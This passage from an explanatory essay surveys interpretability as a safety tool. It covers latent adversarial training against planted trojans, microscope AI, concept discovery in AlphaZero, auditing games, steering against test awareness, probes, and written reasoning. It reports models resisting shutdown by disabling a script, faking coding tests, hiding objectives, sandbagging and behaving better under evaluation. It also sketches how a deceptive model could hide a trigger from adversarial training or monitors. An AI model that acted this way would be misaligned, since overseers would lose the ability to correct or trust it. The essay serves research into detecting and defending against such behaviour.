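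Casper and colleagues planted trojans, which are hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger, in several models. They then trained each model further on clean data, using ordinary or latent adversarial training, and measured how well this removed the trojans. Words can't change by tiny amounts, so with text the "ordinary" adversary altered the lists of numbers that represent them.

| Task and model | Planted trojans | Latent compared with ordinary adversarial training |
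|---|---|---|
| Classifying images (ResNet-50) | Four with a pasted patch as the trigger | 68% greater improvement |
| Classifying images (ResNet-50) | Four with a natural feature of the image as the trigger | 1.5% greater improvement |
| Detecting injuries in text (DeBERTa-v3-large) | Eight mislabelled passages, each repeated 250 times | 1.0% greater improvement |
| Writing text (Llama-2-7b-chat), on Anthropic's data | Eight keywords that produce nonsense | Better |
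| Writing text (Llama-2-7b-chat), on the BeaverTails data | The same eight keywords | Worse |

The percentages compare how much each method improved the best available trade-offs between forgetting trojans and doing the normal task well. The researchers also tested the classifiers against attacks not used in training. The latent method's improvement was 68% greater against 18 kinds of attack on images, but only 1.1% greater against misleading passages people wrote for Ziegler and colleagues' project.

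The result for pasted patches is impressive because the training removed hidden behaviour without showing the model the trigger. But the advantage almost disappeared for natural triggers, and a deceptive model would be more likely to be triggered by something that occurs naturally, such as a date or a news story. In Llama 2, some versions of both methods made the trojans more entrenched.

Casper and colleagues let the adversary make any change that increased the error. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues used targeted attacks, which alter a language model's activations to bring out a specific kind of failure. They added the method to existing kinds of training to help models resist jailbreaks, to remove backdoors (also called trojans), and to make models forget harmful knowledge. They also cite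 an earlier experiment with a model trained to behave harmfully when a prompt indicated that the year was 2024. Ordinary adversarial training could strengthen that backdoor.

Developers can use a targeted attack without knowing the trigger, but they have to specify the bad behaviour. That is reasonable if they want to stop a model from giving instructions for a weapon. Targeted attacks help less against the unforeseen failures that Casper and colleagues had in mind.

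### Whether this version needs interpretability

Developers can run latent adversarial training on a model they don't understand at all. They need access to the model's activations but don't have to know what the activations mean, because the adversary calculates which changes to them increase the error. The method therefore uses a model's internals for safety, but it isn't really an end goal for interpretability.

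Interpretability could still improve relaxed adversarial training. Casper and colleagues chose which layer to alter by trying many, and they admit that it is hard to interpret the size of a change or choose $\epsilon$ in a principled way. If researchers could read the activations, they could restrict the adversary to changes with a clear meaning, such as "it is now 2030" or "nobody is watching". They could also check whether training had removed a bad behaviour or only made it harder to trigger.

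The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano used to work, has studied how to estimate probabilities like those in Hubinger's penalty. Its *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* compares two methods for estimating the chance that a model will produce a very rare output, in a simple setting where the model chooses a single token. Importance sampling concentrates on inputs that are likely to cause the output, then corrects for having chosen them. Activation extrapolation starts from the model's activations on ordinary inputs and estimates how often more extreme ones would occur. ARC hopes that such estimates could help prevent worst-case behaviour, including deception. Importance sampling would not help with RSA-2048, because someone would still have to produce an input containing the factors. Activation extrapolation might, but only if the model's activations on ordinary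 inputs contain some sign of the hidden behaviour.

### Small changes and hidden switches

A model can withstand every small change to its activations and still be deceptive. Suppose the RSA-2048 model uses a single number to record whether the factors have appeared. The number is 0 on ordinary inputs and 10 when the factors appear, and the model misbehaves whenever it is above 8. An adversary that can change activations by at most 3 can only raise the number to 3 on ordinary inputs, so it will never trigger the bad behaviour, and training will have nothing to correct.

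With a limit of 9, the adversary could flip the switch. But an adversary with that much freedom might be able to make any model misbehave, even a perfectly honest one, for example by pushing the last few layers straight towards a harmful word. Christiano's two conditions for pseudo-inputs therefore apply here too. The changes have to be small enough for a good model to withstand and large enough to expose a bad one, and nobody knows whether any limit meets both conditions. Casper and colleagues also kept the altered activations within the range they had seen on unaltered inputs. This avoids meaningless activations but could exclude ones that only the trigger produces.

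A deceptive model might spread its check for the factors over many neurons in a scrambled form, rather than use a single switch, so that no simple change would mean "factors seen". Developers could start latent adversarial training early, when a model's first attempts at deception may be crude enough for the adversary to find. That seems plausible, but Casper and colleagues didn't test it, since they planted the trojans first and tried to remove them afterwards.

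The model might also learn to resist artificial changes while still responding to the real trigger. The entrenched trojans in Llama 2 show that more training on clean data can strengthen hidden behaviour. Casper and colleagues could discover this because they had planted the trojans themselves and knew which triggers to test. Developers who suspected a real model of deception would not know its trigger, so they would need some way to inspect its internals to find out whether the training had worked.

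## Learning from a model without letting it act (microscope AI)

All the proposals so far try to make a model safe enough to use. With microscope AI, developers would instead train a model on data about some subject and study what it had learned. People would then act on that knowledge themselves, without using the model in the normal sense.

Olah described microscope AI in 2019 as the last of his four uses for interpretability. He credited Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen with much of the thinking and Nick Cammarata with the name. According to evhub, Olah noticed that people in AI safety often discussed avoiding a reckless race but seemed to accept that somebody had to build agents, AI systems that take actions in the world. He thought agents looked inevitable mainly because so many people saw them as the shortest path to advanced AI.

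### Studying a model instead of asking it questions

In AI safety, an oracle is a system that only answers questions. Olah used Google Translate to explain how a microscope differs from an oracle. Someone who types in a sentence and reads the translation is using it as an oracle. To use it as a microscope, she would need an interface to everything the system had learned about the two languages, such as which words it treats as near-synonyms, and she might never ask it to translate anything.

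Olah also compared neural networks to telescopes. Someone who looks through a telescope learns a little about its lenses and much more about the stars. Similarly, someone who studies a network learns about the data it was trained on. For example, Olah learned a lot about telling dogs apart by studying image classifiers.

An agent with bad goals can do harm directly, and an oracle can do harm by choosing answers that manipulate whoever reads them. A model used only as a microscope has neither opportunity, because nobody gives it tasks or acts on its answers. Charbel-Raphaël suggests a strict definition in which safety comes from running the model only halfway, so that people see activations but never an output.

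Developers would still have to train the model, and commenters on evhub's post disagreed about how safe that would be. Gurkenglas argued that an oracle needs some incentive to give useful answers, while microscopes "cannot help but understand" what people show them. Ofer replied that a microscope needs training too, and that training a model to predict the next word already rewards it for answering a question. The model becomes a microscope only through how people use it afterwards, so the training itself has to be safe.

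Steven Byrnes thought it was important that the model never consider the effects of its outputs, because then it couldn't manipulate anyone. An agent has to consider the effects of what it does, since even a robot vacuum cleaner must predict what will happen when it turns its wheels, but a purely predictive model might not have to. Byrnes was generally optimistic that a safe way to train such a model exists, but he didn't think anyone had found it. He half-joked about burying the computer in a bunker, training the model under encryption, then cutting the power and digging it up to see what it had learned. Even then, a misaligned system might have left something on the hard drive to manipulate the people inspecting it.

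Gurkenglas suggested giving the model almost no information about the world, perhaps by training it only on an abstract game, so that it couldn't tailor an attack to human readers. Byrnes pointed out that such a model couldn't help find the cause of Alzheimer's disease. A model with more information about subjects people care about is likely to have more information about people too.

### Hubinger's version

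In his 2020 overview of 11 proposals, Hubinger set out microscope AI in two steps:

1. Train a predictive model on the data that people want to understand, and use interpretability tools to verify that it isn't performing any optimisation.
2. Use the tools to understand what the model has learned about the data, and let that guide human decisions.

The plan therefore needs interpretability in steps 1 and 2. Step 1 is much harder because the tools must show that something is absent from the whole model, while step 2 is useful even if they recover only a fraction of what the model knows.

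Hubinger assessed every proposal on outer alignment, inner alignment and two kinds of competitiveness. He thought microscope AI probably failed on outer alignment, because of an argument by Christiano about perfect predictors. An ideal predictor's hypotheses would include every process that might have generated its data, and some of those processes would contain intelligent beings. These beings could predict accurately for a while and then slant the predictions for their own purposes. Hubinger didn't think this ruled out the proposal, because the argument concerns an ideal that no computer can reach, and practical approximations could be completely fine. If the tools can detect optimisation, they might also prevent the problem.

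On inner alignment, developers would aim to have no internal optimiser, rather than one with the right goal, and would halt if they found one. This avoids many of the worst difficulties, but it assumes a clear difference between optimising and merely modelling the world, and Hubinger wasn't sure that there is one. For example, a model that predicts an expert chess player's moves may have to work out which moves are good, and the obvious way to do that is to search for them. More generally, any model that can identify somebody's best action probably has to run some kind of optimisation to do so. Developers would have to rule out questions about the best action, get the model to estimate the answers without optimising, or find a way to make sure the optimisation was harmless.

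Language models are hard to classify as either predictors or optimisers, because they learn to predict text written by people who have plans, and there is some evidence that the models plan too. Even if the distinction is clear in theory, a model might begin to optimise and become deceptive before interpretability tools could detect it.

Hubinger was more hopeful about training competitiveness, meaning whether developers with a reasonable lead could use the method without losing that lead. GPT-2's success suggested that training powerful predictors would be affordable. It was unclear how many resources it would take to extract their knowledge, since that would depend on the tools.

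He was least sure about performance competitiveness, meaning whether the result could do the jobs that people want advanced AI to do. A microscope can't control a robot's hand or make thousands of small decisions that are each worth too little to justify hiring a person. But if people mainly want AI for a few important decisions, such as those of a chief executive or an AI researcher, it may be enough to give better information to the person who makes them. Some customers might even pay more for a human decision-maker, since other people would find it easier to negotiate with one.

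In the Future of Life Institute interview *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment, and Proposals for Building Safe Advanced AI*, Hubinger gave managing a factory as an example of a job that microscope AI might not be able to do, because it requires very quick responses. He thought microscope AI would do fairly well at helping people build a second, more capable AI system. People could study the microscope to learn how AI systems and training work, then use that knowledge to make the second system safe. This may be the most important use, because the microscope would only have to stay competitive long enough to produce a safe agent.

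### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

The best-documented attempt to learn something new from a model's internals comes from chess. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned the game entirely by playing against itself. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues searched its internals for chess concepts that people already had. They found evidence of some and traced when these appeared during training. Because the study was a search for known concepts, it was unlikely to teach anyone anything new about chess. Charbel-Raphaël cited the fact that it didn't as an argument against microscope AI.

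Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, went looking for concepts that people did not have. AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and judges positions, with a search through possible continuations. At each step the search settles on one line of play and rejects others. The researchers assumed that if a concept lay behind AlphaZero's choice, it should be more strongly present in the chosen line than in the rejected ones. They therefore looked for a direction $v$ in the network's activations such that

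$$v \cdot z_t^{+} > v \cdot z_{t,j}^{-} \quad \text{for every step } t \text{ and every rejected line } j,$$

where $z_t^{+}$ is the list of activations for the chosen line at step $t$ and $z_{t,j}^{-}$ is the list for rejected line $j$. They also wanted most of the entries in $v$ to be zero, so that it would capture one concept and little else.

Many directions could satisfy this condition without being worth a grandmaster's time. In her talk *Alignment and Interpretability*, Kim (2023) described how she and her colleagues narrowed them down.

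- To make sure a concept was teachable, they picked positions in which it was strongly present and trained a second AI system to copy AlphaZero's moves there. If this did not help the student find AlphaZero's moves in positions it had never seen, they dropped the concept. Kim said that they filtered out 96% of the concepts.
- To make sure it was new, they used only positions where the final AlphaZero disagreed with a slightly earlier version that was already superhuman. They also tried to rebuild each concept out of patterns from human games and out of patterns from the same number of AlphaZero's games. They kept the concepts that AlphaZero's patterns reproduced better.

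Lisa Schut, a strong chess player herself, then went through the remaining concepts by hand to remove silly ones.

Four grandmasters took part in the final test. They first chose moves in a set of positions, then saw what AlphaZero would have played there, and finally chose moves in new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better in the last round than in the first, some considerably. Kim thought this was remarkable, because coaches can spend months or even years teaching players of this strength one new thing. But there were concepts that none of the four learned.

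In one of the positions, a grandmaster wanted to make the textbook move of developing a bishop to e3, where it would help control the centre. AlphaZero put the bishop on g5 instead and later gave up its queen for a bishop and a knight. Players usually value a queen at nine points and the other two pieces at six together, so they rarely make such a trade without an immediate reward such as checkmate. AlphaZero made it to provoke weaknesses in Black's position and dominate the board in the long run. The grandmasters could follow the idea once they had seen it, and one of them called it clever.

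### What the internals contributed

Stephen Casper, who led the study of latent adversarial training, thought this might be the most impressive interpretability research anyone had done. Charbel-Raphaël also called it a very cool paper, but described it as detailed behavioural analysis with some guidance from the model's internals.

He has a point, because the grandmasters saw only AlphaZero's moves, not anything from inside it, and had to work out the idea behind them. Kim and her colleagues deliberately gave them no explanations, to avoid the failures she had found in methods that explain a model's decision by highlighting the parts of the input that mattered. She had spent years on such methods, and in 2018 she and others found that some of them gave almost the same explanations for a trained network as for one with random weights.

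The internals did determine which positions the grandmasters studied. That could be very valuable, since AlphaZero can play more games than any coach could review. The abstract of the published version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), compares finding new concepts to finding a needle in a haystack. But Schut and colleagues describe no control group, so we can't tell how much this selection helped. The players might have improved just as much by studying any positions where the two versions of AlphaZero disagreed. They might also have done better because they had got used to the exercise or found the second set of positions easier. A follow-up could give one group of players positions selected using the concepts and another group positions chosen without looking inside the network.

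Go players have had a similar opportunity for longer. Daniel Filan reviewed evhub's post about a year after it appeared and observed that people could already download Go programs stronger than AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. These programs had changed how people play in the corners and made it easier to review games. But as far as Filan knew, players had learned all of this from the programs' moves and estimates of who was winning, and nothing from their internals. Researchers didn't even know whether the programs had learned the mathematics of the late endgame, the one part of Go that people have worked out exactly. Filan couldn't tell whether this was because nobody had tried hard enough.

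Reading out a model's most advanced knowledge may be especially difficult. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a 270-million-parameter network that plays chess at grandmaster level. Its early layers represented human ideas, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength, accuracy fell to 50–65%. Those layers may contain the ideas people would most like to learn, in a form that human vocabulary doesn't fit. Or they may just have discarded information the network no longer needed.

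Claims of scientific discovery from a model's internals should face the same test as the chess study. Suppose a model learns to diagnose a disease from blood samples, and researchers who study its activations find that it relies on an unexpected pattern in the blood. They would need to show that the pattern is real by checking it in other patients. To credit interpretability with the discovery, they would also need to show that simpler methods would have missed it. One such method is to alter the blood data and see how the diagnosis changes, which requires no access to the internals.

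### Whether people would settle for microscopes

Charbel-Raphaël first objects that microscope AI goes against almost every economic incentive. A company can sell an agent that does the work, while people can only use a microscope to learn how they might do it themselves. Olah mostly agreed. He accepted the writer Gwern's argument that systems built as tools tend to turn into agents because agents are more useful, and he put most of his hope in the other three uses of interpretability.

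He did see two ways that microscopes might still matter. Machine learning researchers might come to care more about understanding models and less about beating benchmarks. Or one group of developers might get so far ahead that it could use only microscopes for a while and spend that time learning how to align agents. Neither has happened, and the leading companies now compete to sell agents.

The restriction is also easy to abandon, because once a powerful predictive model exists, its owners or anyone who steals it can deploy it at any time. The plan protects people only while everyone with access to the model chooses not to deploy it. It therefore depends on coordination more than retargeting or adversarial training do, since those would at least produce a safer model.

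### Whether a microscope could discover anything

Charbel-Raphaël also argues that discovery requires agency. He considers three kinds of fact. If a fact is already written down, people can look it up and don't need microscope AI. If it isn't in the data at all, finding it takes experiments or active thinking, and a system that did either would be an agent. The third kind is hidden in the data as a deep pattern nobody has noticed. He suspects that a model able to find these facts just by absorbing data would have to be more capable than the great mathematician Ramanujan, and so would probably be too dangerous to build.

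His argument is strongest for mathematics, where progress takes long chains of deliberate thought. In other sciences, hidden patterns can be statistical. A model that isn't brilliant in general could still find a faint signal across a million blood samples, because it can compare far more samples than a person can. People could also read a hypothesis off the model, test it in a laboratory themselves and add the results to the training data. This would be slower than letting an AI system run the laboratory, but the only agents involved would be human.

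The evidence from AlphaZero is inconclusive. Charbel-Raphaël points out that it is an agent and not a pure microscope, and it found its new ideas by playing millions of games. This supports his claim that exploration helps, but AlphaZero explored only on a simulated board.

He also doubts that anyone would bother to read knowledge out of a network when there are easier ways to learn. He doesn't think people could learn category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics, by reverse engineering the brain of the mathematician Terence Tao, when they find it hard enough to learn from textbooks in plain English. He expects general-purpose AI systems to become excellent teachers that can explain new concepts directly, which would make work like the chess study obsolete.

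Having the model teach people directly would work well if it could explain what it has learned truthfully and in words. AlphaZero can't explain anything in words, and a language model's explanation may not match what it actually does. A deceptive model could deliberately mislead people. A system that teaches by answering questions is also an oracle, so it brings back the risk of manipulation that microscope AI was supposed to avoid. The same problem arises if people rely on a second AI system to describe the first one's activations in plain English. Only people who can check the internals for themselves get the full safety benefit, and this is the hardest way to learn.

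### Knowledge that is dangerous in itself

People can misuse what they learn from a model even if the model itself never acts. For example, if a model trained on data about viruses had learned what makes them spread, someone could use that knowledge to start a pandemic.

Hubinger raises a related concern about STEM AI, another proposal in his overview, in which developers train a model only on problems in science, engineering and mathematics. He thinks such a model could bring huge benefits, such as cures for major diseases. But it could also produce technology that makes advanced AI much easier to build without making it any easier to align. Microscope AI has the advantage that people can use it to study alignment. But if it showed how training works, it would be just as useful to someone who only wanted to build a more powerful agent.

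Developers could limit the danger by choosing the data carefully. Narrow models for chess or blood testing are unlikely to reveal anything catastrophic, but they are also unlikely to replace the general-purpose agents that worried Olah.

### The method without the safety plan

The chess study used part of the microscope method by finding something in a network's internals that helped people learn, but it did not carry out the safety plan. AlphaZero has a built-in search, so it would fail Hubinger's check for optimisation. The grandmasters' new knowledge also didn't replace a dangerous system, because nobody was going to give AlphaZero control of anything beyond a chess game.

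A medical model of the kind described above would come closer, because it would only make predictions and doctors would decide how to use them. But a narrow diagnostic model is unlikely to be dangerous anyway, so keeping it from acting adds almost no safety. The plan would reduce risk only if developers had a model that could be a powerful agent and chose to study it instead, and they would need to know that it was not already optimising for something. Scientific success with narrow models would not show that developers can make that check or that they would choose not to let a powerful model act.

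Kim thinks such work could improve safety in a different way. She thinks unexpected behaviour is most likely to come from concepts that machines have and people lack, as with a famous move by AlphaGo in 2016 that Go players still don't fully understand. If people learned some of those concepts, they would be better prepared for such surprises and could tell machines more precisely what they want. This would help even if nobody gave up using agents. Her proposal is much less definite than Olah's plan, though, because she doesn't say how many of a machine's concepts people would have to learn to oversee it safely.

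## Narrower goals, from finding problems before release to research without a fixed end

Nobody is close to reading a whole model, listing all its features or replacing its goal, and many researchers now aim for less. Some would be satisfied with a reliable check of each model before its release. Others have no fixed end goal and judge research by whether it helps with an existing safety problem.

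### A medical scan for models

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared such a check-up to a brain scan. Developers would examine a finished model for problems such as tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that jailbreaks could exploit. If they found one, they would train the model further and scan it again, as a doctor might use a second MRI to see whether a treatment is working. Amodei warned against training models directly on what the tools show, because he wanted the scan to remain an independent test.

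Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei's own prediction was more cautious. He would bet strongly on the scan working within five to ten years, by 2030 to 2035. He worried that this would be too late for AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which he thought could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

This goal is more modest than Olah's, because a scan that misses some problems is still useful. But it is hard to tell whether a scan detects "most" problems, since nobody has a full list of the problems in a real model.

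In October 2026, Anthropic reported in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that interpretability had become an important part of how it assesses alignment. It said that all its recent system cards, which describe new models' abilities and risks, include interpretability evidence. It did not mention the 2027 target or estimate what share of problems its methods catch, so although Anthropic uses the scan routinely, it has not shown how reliable the scan is. Anthropic also retired the wider alignment goal it had planned to meet by October 1, under which it reported this work, and said it was still thinking about which alignment goals work best.

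### Planting a problem for others to find

Researchers can measure what a scan catches if they plant the problems themselves. In an auditing game, one team gives a model a hidden flaw and other teams try to discover it, much as Olah's colleagues did with altered image classifiers. In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues published an auditing game that used the version of Claude whose hidden objective was to please reward models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Amodei wrote that some teams used interpretability tools productively.

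It is less clear that those tools would find a goal nobody had planted. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team praised the game but pointed out that the teams playing it received a dataset containing some of the documents used to plant the goal. Those documents were obviously suspicious, so some solutions amounted to an elaborate search for them. If a model developed a goal by itself, there might be no such documents to find.

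Four teams are also too few to compare tools, and people can't play again once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, which could play thousands of times. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another faked solutions to impossible coding problems by writing in the answers the tests expected. Half the versions learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess, using a stronger method for some than for others.

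The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with each model and use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A second model writes many passages for the target to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| A second model sets up many chats in which the target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
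| A second model writes many openings that the target must use for its answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries of earlier automated tests | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't require access to activations. Tools that use activations helped mainly with the easiest targets, which were the models that had learned from documents and had weaker training against confessing. They raised the average success rate on these models from 40.2% to 46.9%, while the plain-text tool reached 86.6%. On models with stronger training against confessing, the agent did slightly worse with activation-based tools than with chat alone.

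Sparse autoencoders did help in some cases. One model argued against AI regulation whenever a user brought up specific legislation. The agent discovered this in only 1 of 16 attempts by chatting with the model. It succeeded in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which showed it features for AI governance and criticism of government and led it to ask about AI policy. It succeeded in 14 with an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. With either of two tools that don't use the model's internals, it succeeded in 15.

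At other times the agent failed to follow up a good clue. For the model that faked coding solutions, the autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked some generic questions about coding and never looked for faked tests. A better auditor might have learned more from the same tool, so the scores partly reflect the limits of Claude Haiku 4.5.

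Every model in the benchmark had something to hide, and the agent always had to make ten guesses. The success rates therefore don't show whether it would have cleared a harmless model, which is the other half of what a developer needs from a check-up. Even without false alarms, an audit has to be very good before a clean result means much. Let $p$ be the chance, before the audit, that a model has a hidden problem, and let $d$ be the chance that the audit finds a problem if there is one. After a clean audit, the chance of a problem is

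$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d)+(1-p)}.$$

If $p$ is 10%, a clean audit lowers the chance of a problem to about 4.5% if the audit catches 58% of problems, and to about 1.1% if it catches 90%. A model that is trying to hide would probably be harder to catch than average, so a clean audit would be weaker evidence in the case that matters most.

Auditors can't always rely on behaviour either. In another game, run by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, access to the models' inputs and outputs was not enough to identify those that deliberately underperformed on tests.

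### Behaviour that nobody planted

Planted flaws may be unusually easy to see inside a model, because training on a narrow set of examples leaves clear traces. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested interpretability tools on odd model behaviour that nobody had planted.

In one example, a user asked Google's Gemma 3 to explain a short animation script. One function in the script took two numbers, called "max" and "min", and Gemma said that with the values 10 and 2 it would return whole numbers from 2 to 9. The real range was 2 to 11. Gemma made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed the numbers "a" and "b", so the names seem to have misled it.

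The researchers collected many such cases and asked another AI system to predict whether a given edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. They counted an edit as changing the behaviour if it altered how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the difference was 15 points or less. Some predictors saw only the conversation, while others could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder.

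None of the tools improved the predictions, whether the predictor came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. This held even after another AI system spent a night looking for better prompts and settings. The tools usually detected both what the edit would change, such as the names, and the resulting behaviour, but almost never showed that one caused the other. When an edit made a difference, the natural language autoencoder's output included the cause in only 0.6% of cases.

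This weakens the case for the medical scan, because all three tools had helped auditors find planted flaws. But Karvonen and colleagues only let the predictors read activations. They excluded steering, which produced the best-known result from a real release, because it would have come close to running the experiment instead of predicting its outcome.

### What steering revealed about Claude Sonnet 4.5

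When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. According to Google DeepMind, the model had become much better at detecting tests, and it chose the most ethical action whenever it identified a situation as a test. The 0% rate was therefore weak evidence of how it would behave with real users.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic tried to make the model stop believing that it was in a test. As Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, explained, they compared its activations on prompts like "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user". If $a_{\text{test}}$ and $a_{\text{real}}$ are the two lists of activations, their difference is a direction that stands roughly for being tested. The team subtracted some amount $c$ of it from the model's activations $x$ while the model took the alignment tests again:

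$$v = a_{\text{test}} - a_{\text{real}}, \qquad x' = x - c\,v.$$

The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%.

The steering might have caused the 8% rate of misconduct instead of uncovering it, if the direction also contains something related to bad behaviour. Google DeepMind doesn't think this happened but considers it important to check. Several other directions stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it behave any worse. Google DeepMind also regards current alignment tests as highly contrived, so 8% is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use.

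Even so, the result changed what Anthropic could conclude from its own tests, which is more than most interpretability research has achieved. It required very little understanding, since the direction came from a single pair of prompts. Sparse autoencoders did no better, despite years of work on them.

The Jacobian lens, a newer method, could help auditors find thoughts that a model doesn't express. Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic presented it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). It identifies concepts that a model is ready to put into words by measuring how activations affect the model's later output, averaged over many contexts (MindBlog, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, 2026). The researchers think these concepts resemble the small part of human thought that people can report and reason with deliberately.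 If so, the lens might reveal a deceptive plan that takes deliberate reasoning but miss a dishonest habit that works automatically.

### One safeguard among several

Neel Nanda has argued since 2025 that interpretability alone won't reliably find deceptive AI. Models have turned out to be too messy, and in a passage quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he told Wiblin that he saw no realistic way to understand them well enough for "the kind of robust guarantees that some people want". But partial understanding can still help. The interview's introduction suggests that detecting 90% of the concepts a model is using, 90% of the time, should be enough to get by if other techniques fill the gaps.

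Interpretability is most useful in such a combination if it fails in different cases from the other techniques. Suppose a behavioural test and a probe each miss one dangerous model in five. Together they miss only one in 25 if their failures are unrelated, but still one in five if they miss the same models. The steering of Sonnet 4.5 is a good example of a method that complements the others, because it worked where ordinary tests had stopped being informative.

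Companies could also use probes to monitor models after release. Probes require very little extra computation because they reuse numbers the model has already computed, so a company could run them on every conversation and send suspicious ones to a slower, more thorough check. Charbel-Raphaël, normally a critic of interpretability, was very surprised by how well Anthropic's simple probes caught sleeper agents. He wanted to know whether the probes would also work on a model that nobody had trained to be harmful.

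A company can adopt this plan now, without waiting for a complete science. But it can't easily say how safe the combination is, because that depends on how often all the safeguards fail together. The most concerning failures are those caused by a model that knows about the safeguards and tries to get past all of them.

### Reading the reasoning that models write down

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Reading this text takes much less effort than studying activations, and for some questions it works better.

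The team at Google DeepMind found this when it investigated why models sometimes resist being shut down. In the experiment, a model solves maths problems one at a time on a computer. The model learns that the computer will shut down before all the problems are finished, and that it could disable the script responsible. Some models disabled the script, even when the instructions included "please let us shut you down". This looked like a drive for self-preservation.

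The researchers read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning and found that the model was confused by conflicting instructions. It had been told to finish the maths problems and to allow the shutdown, couldn't do both, and sometimes kept working on the problems. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute priority, it complied every time. They ended the investigation there, without examining any activations. The explanation may not hold for every model, because Palisade Research later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown after the same change.

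Researchers can also test which parts of the written reasoning matter. If $s_i$ is the $i$th sentence and $s_{<i}$ is everything before it, they can measure the sentence's importance as

$$P(\text{right answer} \mid s_{<i}, s_i) - P(\text{right answer} \mid s_{<i}).$$

They estimate each probability by letting the model continue from that point about 100 times. If 40 of the continuations from just before the sentence reach the right answer, and 85 from just after it do, the sentence is worth examining more closely.

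But a model's written reasoning can leave out what is driving its behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues found examples of unfaithful reasoning in ordinary use, and many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict even from the written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote nothing about its apparent suspicion that the blackmail test was a set-up.

Future models may also give overseers less reasoning to read. In its companion article on theories of change, Google DeepMind calls models' written reasoning surprisingly faithful but fragile. If training penalises certain thoughts, a model may learn to stop writing them down. Developers may switch to models that reason in lists of numbers, which can hold far more information than words. Charbel-Raphaël thinks they shouldn't. If they do, overseers will need some form of interpretability to recover the reasoning they can now read directly.

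For now, a model's written reasoning is a better starting point than its activations for explaining a particular incident. But reading it gives little protection against a model that leaves out its real reasons, so it can't replace the scan Amodei wants.

### Google DeepMind's pragmatic programme

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind used to aim for complete reverse engineering. In December 2025 it announced that it had changed course, partly because it was disappointed by its own and others' progress. It also thought that models had become interesting enough to study directly, since they now show behaviour that researchers could previously only speculate about. One example is recognising tests, which almost nobody had observed models doing before 2025.

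Under the new programme, a project typically starts from a theory of change, an account of how the work would help the arrival of highly capable AI go well. The researchers then choose an intermediate goal, which Google DeepMind calls a North Star, and a proxy task that they can attempt with current models. The work on Sonnet 4.5 fits this pattern:

- The theory of change is that developers need to know how well aligned future models are.
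- The North Star is to stop models from acting differently when someone tests them.
- The proxy task is to take a current model that behaves differently in tests and suppress the difference.

A proxy task is good if success on it would convince the researchers that they were closer to the North Star. They have to keep checking this because it is easy to do well on a task in a way that defeats its purpose. For example, a lie detector could score perfectly by detecting thoughts like "I should lie now" and still miss a careful liar.

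Researchers should also try the simplest methods first, including ones that don't look inside the model. They can still follow their curiosity, but the team recommends setting a time limit, ideally two weeks, and then looking for a practical test of what they found.

Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang's project, which the team supervised, shows how specific a proxy task can be. Training data sometimes contains a misleading pattern that nobody can remove, such as hints that the model is in training. Casademunt and Juang used data in which every example contained a misleading cue, and tried to stop a model from learning the cue while leaving the data unchanged. After several failed attempts, they succeeded by deleting the directions for unwanted concepts from the model's activations during training. The same method can stop a model from becoming broadly misaligned when it is trained on a narrow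 set of bad examples.

The team is especially interested in what it calls the science of misalignment. Suppose a company's AI system inserts a security hole into important monitoring code. A clearer instruction may be enough if the system was confused, but if it was scheming, the company may have to take drastic action and will need strong evidence to justify this to others. The study of shutdown resistance was an easy first attempt at telling scheming from confusion.

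Google DeepMind thinks interpretability suits this kind of question because researchers only have to explain one incident, whereas to prove that a model is aligned they would have to rule out misbehaviour in every situation. But the investigation starts after something has gone wrong. That is fine if the first incident is small, but it doesn't help if a model waits to misbehave until it can do irreversible damage.

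### Where sparse autoencoders helped

The team's experience with sparse autoencoders did much to change its approach. It spent much of 2024 on them and improved how accurately they reconstruct activations for a given number of active features. But nobody knew how accurate they had to be, or what a small improvement would make possible. Nanda said he had not learned much in the first half of that year.

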